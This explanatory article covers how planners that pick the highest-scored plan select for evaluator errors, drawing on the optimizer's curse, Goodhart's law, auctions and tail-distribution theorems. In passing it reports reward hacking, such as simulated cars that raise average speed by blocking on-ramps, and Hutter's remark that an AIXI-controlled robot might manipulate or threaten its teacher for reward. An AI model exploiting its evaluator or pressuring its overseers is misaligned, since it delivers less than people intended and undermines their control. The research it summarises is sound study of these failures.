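# Choosing the highest-scored plan with an imperfect evaluator: how search selects for evaluation errors

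## What an argmax planner does and what it means for its evaluator to be wrong

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a planner is a procedure that chooses what to do by comparing possible plans. The simplest kind gives each plan a score and carries out the one with the highest score. Mathematicians call this selection argmax, which returns the highest-scored item rather than the score itself. A firm that funds the project with the highest estimated return works this way, as does a robot that simulates a few hundred movements and makes the one with the best predicted result.

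The evaluator's scores are estimates and contain errors, so a plan can rank first because it is good, because its score is too high, or both. The argmax rule does not distinguish between these cases.

### Plans, scores and errors

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation that might come up. The evaluator, which may be a formula, a trained model or a person's judgement, assigns each plan a score, U. The plan's true value, V, is how good it is by the standard the evaluator's designers had in mind, and the planner has no direct access to it. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the evaluator overrates the plan. Where chance affects the outcome, V is the average result, so bad luck does not count as an error.

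Suppose that a delivery company's software compares four routes by the number of minutes each would save over the driver's usual one.

| Route | Score (U) | True value (V) | Error (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Ring road | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Riverside | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Market Street | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The software sends the van through the tunnel because it has no data on the afternoon queue at the entrance. The ring road would have been three minutes faster. In the claim that a planner like this tends to pick the "worst-evaluated" plan, the phrase means the plan whose evaluation is most wrong. Here that is the tunnel, which has the highest score. Market Street has the lowest score, and that score is nearly right.

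An evaluator of plans usually predicts what a plan will lead to and rates the predicted result, and either step can go wrong. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that plan with a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe after a series of actions. The planner rates a plan by how close its predicted end state is to a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the rating was sound, but the predictions it relied on were not. The rating separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94 when applied to the states the arm actually reached, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those states, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

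Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, isolated the other job, scoring. Their planner used the simulator's true physics, so its predictions were exact and every remaining mistake came from the scorer, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of motion clips. Such comparisons fix a score only up to its scale and zero point, so X, the difference U − V, has no meaning until both numbers are in the same units. Bakshi and Bose convert the true return into the scorer's units before subtracting.

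Both groups also point out that an error common to all candidates doesn't change the choice. If every score in the table were 20 minutes higher, the van would still take the tunnel. Errors affect the choice only to the extent that they vary from one plan to the next.

### How many plans there are

With k possible actions at each of T steps, there are k^T plans. A driver with three options at every junction has 59,049 routes through ten junctions, about 3.5 billion through twenty and roughly 1.2 × 10^19 through forty. The number of policies grows even faster, because the exponent is the number of situations the policy has to cover. With three actions and a hundred situations, there are about 5 × 10^47 policies.

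No practical planner evaluates more than a small fraction of the possible plans. Bakshi and Bose's robot compares 256 plans of 20 steps each time it moves. With only two possible actions per step, there would be 1,048,576 plans, and the robot would compare one in 4,096. Its actions actually vary continuously, so the true fraction is far smaller. The planner that Jia and colleagues examined scores 9,000 candidates per plan, in 30 rounds of 300, and samples each new round around the ten highest-scored candidates from the previous one. Neither is a pure argmax planner. The first executes the start of a weighted average of its candidates, with more weight on higher scores, and the second executes the centre of its final search distribution. Both come close to argmax when the search concentrates on a single high-scoring plan.

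A planner that considers every possible plan exists only in theory. The standard example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so that simple explanations count for more (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). It then considers all possible futures up to the end of its life, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each of its own turns. It outputs the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. The reward is AIXI's evaluator, and it too can differ from what people want. Hutter's list of possible behaviours for a robot controlled by AIXI includes manipulating or threatening its teacher for more reward.

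AIXI cannot run on any computer. Hutter described it as "limit-computable", which means that a program could print a series of guesses at the right action and eventually settle on it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that in its default form AIXI is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly the same value. An agent can avoid this obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

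More computing power does not bring exhaustive search much closer either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence, and observes that brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. Progress has come from shortcuts that narrow the search, such as rules of thumb and learned estimates of how promising a position is. These estimates are themselves evaluators with their own errors, so a practical planner can go wrong in more places than the idealized one.

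The idealization is still useful because it removes one of the ways planners fail. Jia and colleagues separate search failures, in which the planner never tries a good plan that its evaluator would have ranked first, from scoring failures, in which the evaluator ranks a bad plan above a good one. They examined 20 failures on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. In 17 of them, the evaluator rated a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner had missed a solution that a larger search could find. On Metaworld, the known solution never beat the planner's own candidates, so the evaluator was already ranking a failing plan above a working one. A planner that considered every plan would have only scoring failures.

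### Why one more plan seems free

A natural argument for considering as many plans as possible is that looking at another plan can never hurt if it uses no extra resources. If the new plan is worse than the current favourite, the planner ignores it, and if it is better, the planner gains.

The argument holds for scores, because the highest of n + 1 numbers is never lower than the highest of the first n. It holds for true value only if the evaluator ranks plans correctly, because the planner switches to a new plan whenever it has a higher score, even if the plan is worse. Without the tunnel on the list, the software picks the ring road, which has a score of 9 and a true value of 10. Adding the tunnel raises the winning score to 12 but lowers the time actually saved to 7.

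One bad addition doesn't show that adding options is generally harmful. In most everyday choices, most extra options are harmless and many are improvements. Whether adding many plans helps or hurts on balance depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed across them.

### Disappointment, regret and worse than random

People who say that a planner has "exploited" its evaluator may mean any of several things. The mildest is disappointment, the amount by which the chosen plan's score exceeds its true value. In the table, this is 12 − 7 = 5 minutes. The next is regret, the true value of the best available plan minus that of the chosen plan, which is 10 − 7 = 3 minutes. The most serious is that the choice is worse than random, meaning that the chosen plan has a lower expected true value than a plan drawn at random from the same candidates.

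Disappointment does not always bring regret. Suppose that repairs close the ring road, leaving the software three routes to compare. It still picks the tunnel, and its forecast is still five minutes too optimistic, but the tunnel is now the best open route. The error harms a manager who promised customers a delivery time based on the forecast, but not somebody who only wants to know which route to take.

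A planner can have regret and still do better than chance. With all four routes open, choosing at random would save (7 + 10 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 6 minutes on average. Using the evaluator, the company chooses the tunnel and saves 7 minutes, which is 3 fewer than the best route would save but 1 more than the random average.

Now suppose the tunnel has a height limit and the van does not fit, so the driver has to turn round and loses six minutes. The route's score is still 12, because the software has no data on the limit, but its true value is −6. Choosing among the four routes at random would save 2.75 minutes on average, so the company would have done better to ignore the scores.

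The relation between error and regret takes one line of algebra. Write c for the chosen plan and b for the truly best one. The planner chose c, so its score is at least as high: V(c) + X(c) ≥ V(b) + X(b). Rearranging gives

V(b) − V(c) ≤ X(c) − X(b).

The left side is the regret, so regret cannot exceed the gap between the error on the chosen plan and the error on the best one. In the original table, the gap is 5 − (−1) = 6 and the regret is 3. The inequality also explains how regret can occur without disappointment. If the software had scored the tunnel correctly at 7 and underrated the ring road at 6, the van would have taken the tunnel and saved exactly the predicted 7 minutes, but it would still have missed the better route.

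A "random" plan is one drawn from the base distribution, which supplies the candidates before any selection takes place. Almost any evaluator can improve on a random draw from all possible sequences of steering commands, because such a draw runs the car off the road, but it is much harder to improve on a draw from the habits of experienced drivers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this comparison to define reward hacking, a common name for exploiting a flawed reward. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the stand-in reward earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. Average speed goes up, but the true reward is lower than with ordinary human driving.

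Bakshi and Bose found a similar drop in a planner for a robot arm that had to open a drawer. The planner drew its candidates from around a policy that imitated demonstrations, and that policy opened the drawer in 10 runs out of 10. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, the planner also opened the drawer every time under the weakest search, but it failed in all 20 runs when the search relied heavily on the scores. The people who supplied the comparisons agreed with the true ranking on about 97% of the pairs they felt able to decide, so careless labelling is a poor explanation for the failures.

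### Goodhart's law

This family of problems is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its spread to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

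Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. In their basic model a regulator admits every state whose measured value reaches some threshold. An argmax planner is the extreme case, in which the threshold rises until one plan is left. They distinguish four variants:

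- Regressional: the score is the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual plans, for which the relationship between score and value that held among ordinary plans no longer holds.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention changes the relationship, as when somebody puts up so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind.
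- Adversarial: another agent with different goals acts in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

The regressional variant is unavoidable, because any inexact measure produces it. Whether it is a case of Goodhart's law is open to dispute. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that the original law does not seem to be about noise, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection is fair as a point about the law's history, but it matters less for a planner, because noise alone is enough to make the winning plan's score too high.

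Goodhart's law can also be classified by what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal among top-scoring options but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In their version of the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum, so a planner would do worse than if it had picked a plan at random.

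### Where the problem comes from

The statistical core of the problem comes from decision analysis, the branch of management science that helps organizations compare options by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. They call this shortfall "disappointment." A statistician's blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), recalls the blogger's own article, which appeared a year after theirs and covered much of the same ground.

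Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, later joined the two ideas under the name "Goodhart's curse". He argued that a powerful optimizer maximizing a proxy U for a true value V will, even without ill intent, seek out the places where U is higher than V. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* split this into three mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy had four by 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the version he wrote with David Manheim in *New paper*. In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagreed about what this meant for the design of agents. Some argued that an agent built to maximize an evaluator's output will search for plans that fool the evaluator, and that researchers should therefore stop treating argmax as the ideal for a capable agent.

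## The optimizer's curse: unbiased estimates still mislead

Smith and Winkler described how the winning plan falls short of its score on average, even when the scores are unbiased. This shortfall requires only random error in the scores and a rule that picks the highest-scored plan.

A score is unbiased if repeated evaluations of the same plan would average to its true value, so that the error X averages zero. For example, consultants might value a $50 million oil field at $40 million in one study and $60 million in the next, but their estimates are unbiased if they average $50 million over many studies. A manager who picks a plan at random, or because it is the simplest, then has no reason to expect disappointment. But if she picks the plan with the highest score, she should expect its true value to be lower than its score, because plans with positive errors are more likely to come first.

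### The proof

As before, c is the chosen plan and b is the truly best one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, writes the proof as a chain of two inequalities:

U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because the planner chose c, the plan with the highest score. The last expression is the error on the best plan. Which plan is best depends only on the true values, so this error averages zero. The expression on the left is the disappointment, so its average is zero or more. It is zero only if the planner always chooses the best plan, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out.

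The proof needs an unbiased score only for the truly best plan. The other scores can be biased, and the errors don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

The top score can be too high on average even when every plan's score is unbiased. "Unbiased" means that the possible scores for a fixed plan average out to its true value, but the planner starts with a score and has to estimate the value behind it. If every plan on the list is worth exactly zero, a plan that scores 2 is still worth zero, although the scores are unbiased.

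### How disappointment grows with the number of plans

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero. The scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If the errors had a standard deviation of $10 million, the winner would fall short of its forecast by $8.5 million on average.

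The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, where the disappointment is about two standard deviations for 30 options. The table compares the expected disappointment with √(2 ln n), where n is the number of options and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Options (n) | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
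|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The formula is an upper limit, which *Gaussian Extremes* (2020), a set of lecture slides, derives from the normal distribution's moment generating function. Let M be the highest of n standard normal errors. For any positive number t, the exponential e^(tM) is one of the n terms e^(tX), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(t²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most n·e^(t²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, which means that e raised to the average of tM is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

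E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), where it also equals √(2 ln n). The ratio of the true average to this bound approaches 1 as n grows, although slowly.

With normal errors, disappointment therefore grows without limit as the number of plans increases, but very slowly. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations of the evaluator's error. That increase may be negligible for a good evaluator, but for a poor one it may exceed all the real differences between plans.

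These figures assume independent errors. Real evaluations often share inputs, as when several plans for an oil field all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $10 million. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score is $5 million too high on average. If the errors always match, the winner's score is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the expected disappointment is zero.

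### A correction to the published figures

Options with equal true values are the extreme case, because their scores differ only through noise. When one option is better, it gets the highest score more often, and its own score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with noise of standard deviation 1.

Their published numbers made the disappointment fade quickly as the options moved apart. An outside consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed an error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, replaced the figures. These are some of the rows:

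| Spacing (Δ) | Disappointment, as published | Disappointment, corrected | Right option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a spacing of 1, the planner picks the right option 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, about two and a half times the published figure. Many copies of the 2006 paper still contain the incorrect column.

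The correction blames the simulation model without saying what was wrong with it, but the old numbers closely match a different quantity, the gap between the winning score and the true value of the *best* option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose between treatments after an experiment, separate this gap from disappointment with an identity:

U(c) − V(c) = [U(c) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)].

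The left side is disappointment. The first bracket is how far the winning score exceeds the value of the best option, and the second is regret. At a spacing of 1, the brackets average 0.22 and 0.32, which add up to the corrected 0.54. Measuring only the first bracket leaves out the value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option.

### Equal noise: the forecast is wrong but the choice is sound

So far, this gives no reason to choose a different plan. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and the planner knows nothing else that favours one plan over another, the plan with the highest score is still the best choice.

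The two leading routes from the delivery example show why. The tunnel scored 12 and the ring road 9. Suppose we know that one is worth 10 and the other 7, but not which is which. If the tunnel is worth 10, both scores are too high by 2. If the tunnel is worth 7, its score is too high by 5 and the ring road's is too low by 1. When errors follow a bell curve, a pair of errors is less likely the larger the sum of their squares. That sum is 8 in the first case and 26 in the second, so the first case is much more likely and the software should choose the tunnel. In the delivery example that choice would be wrong, but no rule that used only the scores could have done better on average. The same comparison works for any two scores and any two true values.

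The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. His example is a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation, and a decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Each pick inflates the forecast a little, and averaging over many situations doesn't cancel the inflation because the bias is always upward. The estimated value of the whole tree is therefore too high, even if every decision in it was sensible.

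Berman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulated experiments. When the treatments really differed, they recommended deploying the one with the highest average to keep regret low, but that average was often a poor predictor of how well the treatment would do. Daniel Feiler, who studies overoptimism, advises choosing the option that looks best and then lowering expectations for it (*Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler*, The Dartmouth, 2017).

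It is hard to know how much to lower the winning plan's score. A new, independent evaluation of that plan is unbiased because the planner did not use it to choose. But it estimates the value of the chosen plan, which may be lower than the best plan's. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) notes that no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for every set of options, so any correction has to rely on an outside assumption about the options.

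### Unequal noise: the choice itself goes wrong

Now suppose a raffle winner can take one prize from a table. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 1. The other n prizes are widgets worth 1 each, which the winner finds hard to judge, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 4. All the estimates are unbiased and independent, and the winner takes the prize with the highest estimate.

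A widget needs an error of +9 to match a book that scores exactly 10. That is 2.25 standard deviations, and any one widget has a 1.2% chance of it. With a hundred widgets on the table, the chance that at least one manages it is 1 − 0.988^100, or about 70%. Allowing for the noise on the book as well gives these results:

| Widgets (n) | A widget wins | Average true value of the chosen prize |
|---|---|---|
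| 1 | 1.5% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.04 |

The book and the winner's ability to judge any particular prize are unchanged. If the noise on the widgets had been 1, like the book's, the winner would have rated any of a thousand widgets above the book only about once in ten million raffles.

With a thousand widgets, the regret is almost 9 out of a possible 9, but the winner still does slightly better than a random draw, which is worth 1.01 on average. With ten thousand widgets, the winner does worse than a random draw, taking the book less than once in a million raffles instead of once in 10,001. The difference in value is under a thousandth of a unit because nearly all the prizes are widgets. Independent, normal noise can waste almost all of a good option's advantage, but here it can't make the outcome worse than a widget.

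In the raffle, the prizes that are hard to judge are also the bad ones. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a blog post by titotal, removes that feature. It simulates a charity evaluator that ranks 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and every programme's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50. The top-ranked programme typically saves about 50 fewer lives than forecast, but it is actually the best one slightly more than half the time, and picking it is still the right policy.

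The blogger then makes the errors four times as large for half of the programmes, the speculative ones, without changing their average quality. A speculative programme now comes first 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. Discarding every speculative programme and picking the highest-scored of the rest would save nearly twice as many lives. This loss can occur even when the noisy options aren't bad, because a planner that treats all scores alike ignores the fact that scores for well-studied programmes are better evidence of which ones are good. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which discounts noisier scores more heavily, recovers most of this loss when the noise levels are known.

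*How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that when three or more equally good options have normal errors, an option even slightly noisier than the rest is chosen more often than its equal share. The extra noise makes it rank both first and last more often, but ranking last is no worse for its chances than ranking second, because the planner picks only the top-scored option. With only two such options, each is chosen half the time, however different their noise.

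When a planner doesn't know which of its scores are noisy, a very high score can be a warning that the score is unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012) make this argument about people and firms in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. When luck affects some results much more than others, the most extreme results come disproportionately from the group more affected by luck, and the very top performers can be less able on average than those just below them.

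### The winner's curse in auctions

Economists knew of a similar effect, the winner's curse, long before 2006. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, and Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reviewed the evidence that followed. It can arise when several companies bid for the right to drill on land that is worth the same to all of them, and each has its own unbiased estimate of that worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be the one whose experts were most over-optimistic. Thaler distinguishes a winner who loses money by paying more than the land is worth from one who makes a smaller profit than expected. Only the second, milder version corresponds to the disappointment in the optimizer's curse.

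Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction when they should have made $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively, although winners have more reason to doubt their own estimates when they have more rivals.

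Evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, which used a lower discount rate and other assumptions, found that the firms made money overall but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas a planner uses one evaluator to score many plans. The same statistics apply to both, because the highest of several noisy estimates determines the outcome. The consequences differ because a bidder pays a price based on its own overestimate, so optimism alone can ruin the bidder even when nobody else relies on the forecast.

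### Searching without a list

The examples so far all involve a list of options, but many planners never make one. Gradient search, for example, starts from a single plan and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score fastest. It might visit only a few dozen plans, so it may seem to avoid comparing thousands of scores that are too high or too low by chance.

A plan's score is the sum of its true value and the evaluator's error, so the slope of the score is the sum of their slopes. A step that raises the score may do so by improving the plan or by increasing the error, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases.

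A planner that sets a single dial illustrates the problem. Let x be the dial's offset from its ideal setting, and let the true value be V(x) = −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0. The planner's score is V(x) + gx, where the error gx depends on a random number g that averages zero and stays fixed during the search. The score at every setting is therefore unbiased. The score is highest at x = g, so the search ends there, with a score of g²/2 and a true value of −g²/2. If g is 2, the planner forecasts a value of 2 and gets −2, when leaving the dial at x = 0 would have given 0. If g is −2, the dial moves the other way and the values are the same. The disappointment, which is the score minus the true value, is g² and so is never negative. Half of it is regret, the value lost by moving the dial away from its ideal setting.

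*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the forecasting bias for any procedure that optimizes an objective estimated from data, whether or not it lists its options. The derivation uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The paper also connects the bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. When noise varies from place to place, the problem from the raffle also arises. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a search for the highest point of a curve. The search sometimes lands far from the real peak, in a stretch where the measurements are noisier, because it can select a large overestimate there and ignores the underestimates.

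The effect can be large in practice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. They then trained a model on past placements, optimized the assignment against the model's predictions and used the standard method to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those estimates are wrong, and one of the teams that published them has since developed estimates that don't depend on a predictive model.

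Bastani and colleagues also found that using one model to choose the policy and a separately trained one to judge it does not always help. Separate data would be enough if each model's errors were pure noise. But methods that keep a model from overfitting also pull its predictions towards zero wherever data are scarce, and two models built the same way can share that error. Of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that reported benefits from data-driven decisions, all but two measured those benefits using a model's predictions.

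## When more search stops helping: the distribution of errors

Yudkowsky described Goodhart's curse as a powerful optimizer's tendency to find the plans that its evaluator overrates. According to the page that defined the term, on the website Arbital, the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, quoted that statement and worked out some of the conditions. They found that whether the curse occurs depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

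### Search as a filter

In their model, a planner draws plans from the base distribution, discards every plan that scores below a threshold t, and carries out one of the rest. A stronger search has a higher threshold. The expected true value of the plan carried out is E[V | U ≥ t], the mean for all plans that score at least t. Thomas and Kwa also assume that errors are independent of true value, so a good plan and a bad plan are equally likely to get an error of any given size.

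Best-of-n sampling is close to this filter, except that the threshold depends on which plans the planner happens to draw. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula for it. Let Q(r) be the average true value of plans whose score beats a fraction r of the base distribution. The winner of n draws is then worth, on average,

∫ Q(r) · n·r^(n−1) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

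The factor n·r^(n−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank, and it concentrates near the top as n grows. With 64 draws, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a strong search will find, because most of the plans in that average never win. Drawing more plans never hurts if Q never falls as r rises, but if Q rises and then falls, the value of best-of-n has at most one peak as n grows.

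### Normal errors: a higher score still means a better plan

Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances σV² and σX². A plan with score u could have any true value v, in which case its error is u − v. The likelihood of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v²/(2σV²) − (u − v)²/(2σX²)).

As a function of v, this is a bell curve, so its average is at its peak. The slope of the exponent is zero at the peak, which means that v/σV² = (u − v)/σX². Solving for v gives

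E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σX²).

On average, a plan's score divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, plans that score 6 have an average true value of 3. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, that average falls to 0.6.

The fraction is the same at every score, so doubling the score doubles the expected true value. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 plans has a true value of 1.09 on average, the best of a thousand 2.29 and the best of a million 3.44. The chosen plan's true value also falls short of its score by these same amounts on average, but a planner that only wants a good plan should keep searching as long as search takes little compute.

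El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring plans in the same case. The correlation falls towards zero as the selection becomes stricter, although very slowly. This is consistent with the formula because the average value of the top-scoring plans still rises with the threshold, even though ranking within a narrow band of top scores gives little information about which plan is better.

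### The cheapest way to a high score

A plan can get a high score from high value, a large overestimate by the evaluator, or some of each. High scores usually come from whichever combination of value and overestimate is most likely.

When values and errors are both standard normal, a score of 6 is most likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3. That pair has a density proportional to e^−9, while a value of 6 with an error of 0 has e^−18, so the even split is about 8,100 times as likely. The density of a normal distribution falls quickly in the tails, so fewer than 1% of draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5.

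Thomas and Kwa contrast this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which have heavier tails. The exponent for (3, 3) is now −3.46, but for (6, 0) or (0, 6) it is only −2.45. Each of the uneven pairs is therefore about 2.8 times as likely as (3, 3), and this ratio grows with the score. A very high score then means either a very good plan with almost no error or a mediocre plan with a very large error. The two are equally likely if value and error have the same distribution. If errors have the heavier tail, a very high score is usually due to a large error.

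Their theorem makes this precise. It assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

- If X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the unselected average E[V] as t grows.
- If X has a tail lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

"Subexponential" is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Formally, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. Power-law and log-normal distributions qualify. V's tail is "sufficiently lighter" if t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1. The exact condition on X for the second result is that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

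The proof of the second result compares plans worth less than any chosen value c with plans worth more than c + 1. To reach the threshold, a plan in the first group needs an error of more than t − c, while a plan in the second group can reach it with an error at least one unit smaller. As t rises, the larger errors become so rare relative to the smaller ones that the first group almost disappears from the surviving plans. Nearly every surviving plan is then worth at least c, however large c is.

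When errors are heavy-tailed, an error above 1,001 is nearly as likely as one above 1,000, so a mediocre plan passes the filter about as often as a slightly better one. The plans that pass therefore resemble the ones the planner started with. A plan worth 1,000 could pass without a large error, but the condition on V's tail makes such plans much rarer than errors of that size.

If true values have a sufficiently heavier tail than errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top plans approaches 1. Heavy-tailed errors therefore matter less in a field where a few options are worth thousands of times more than the rest. But when only the errors are heavy-tailed, the problem is serious, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in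 *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can persist despite a penalty on KL divergence from the base distribution.

### Rise, plateau and fall

The theorem describes the limit, but a planner with a finite budget also needs to know what happens before that limit. Suppose half of all plans work, with a true value of 1, and the other half fail, with a true value of 0. A plan that scores s has an error of s − 1 if it works and s if it fails. The table gives the chance that it works for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace (which has exponential tails) with a scale of 1, and a power law whose density falls as 1/x⁴.

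| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law errors, a score of 3 is good evidence that a plan works, but a score of 100 is almost no better than a coin flip. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and true value is bounded above and below, the result of best-of-n depends on the error distribution. As n grows, the true value of the chosen plan approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the average value without selection with heavy-tailed errors.

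More search can start to hurt after only a few draws. Gui and colleagues calculated the best number of draws when half of all plans work and the errors follow Student's t-distribution, a family of bell-like curves with power-law tails. The best number is 5 when the density falls as 1/x² in the tail, 11 when it falls as 1/x⁴, and between 22 and 24 when it falls as 1/x⁶. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best number of draws, but it lowers the value the planner gets at that number.

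El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors are exponential with an average of 0.1, stricter selection raises the average true value to about 0.90, where it stays. If errors follow a power law, the average rises and then drops sharply, eventually to 0.5, the average for a random draw. For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations suggested that the average rises, falls and then rises again, but they could not prove this, and it may be a numerical artefact. Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that a second rise could not last, because log-normal errors are subexponential.

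The point where more search becomes harmful can also come very late. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, value and error both follow power laws, with a heavier tail for the error. The harm appeared only once the selection kept roughly one plan in four million, so testing that evaluator on a thousand plans would have shown only improvement.

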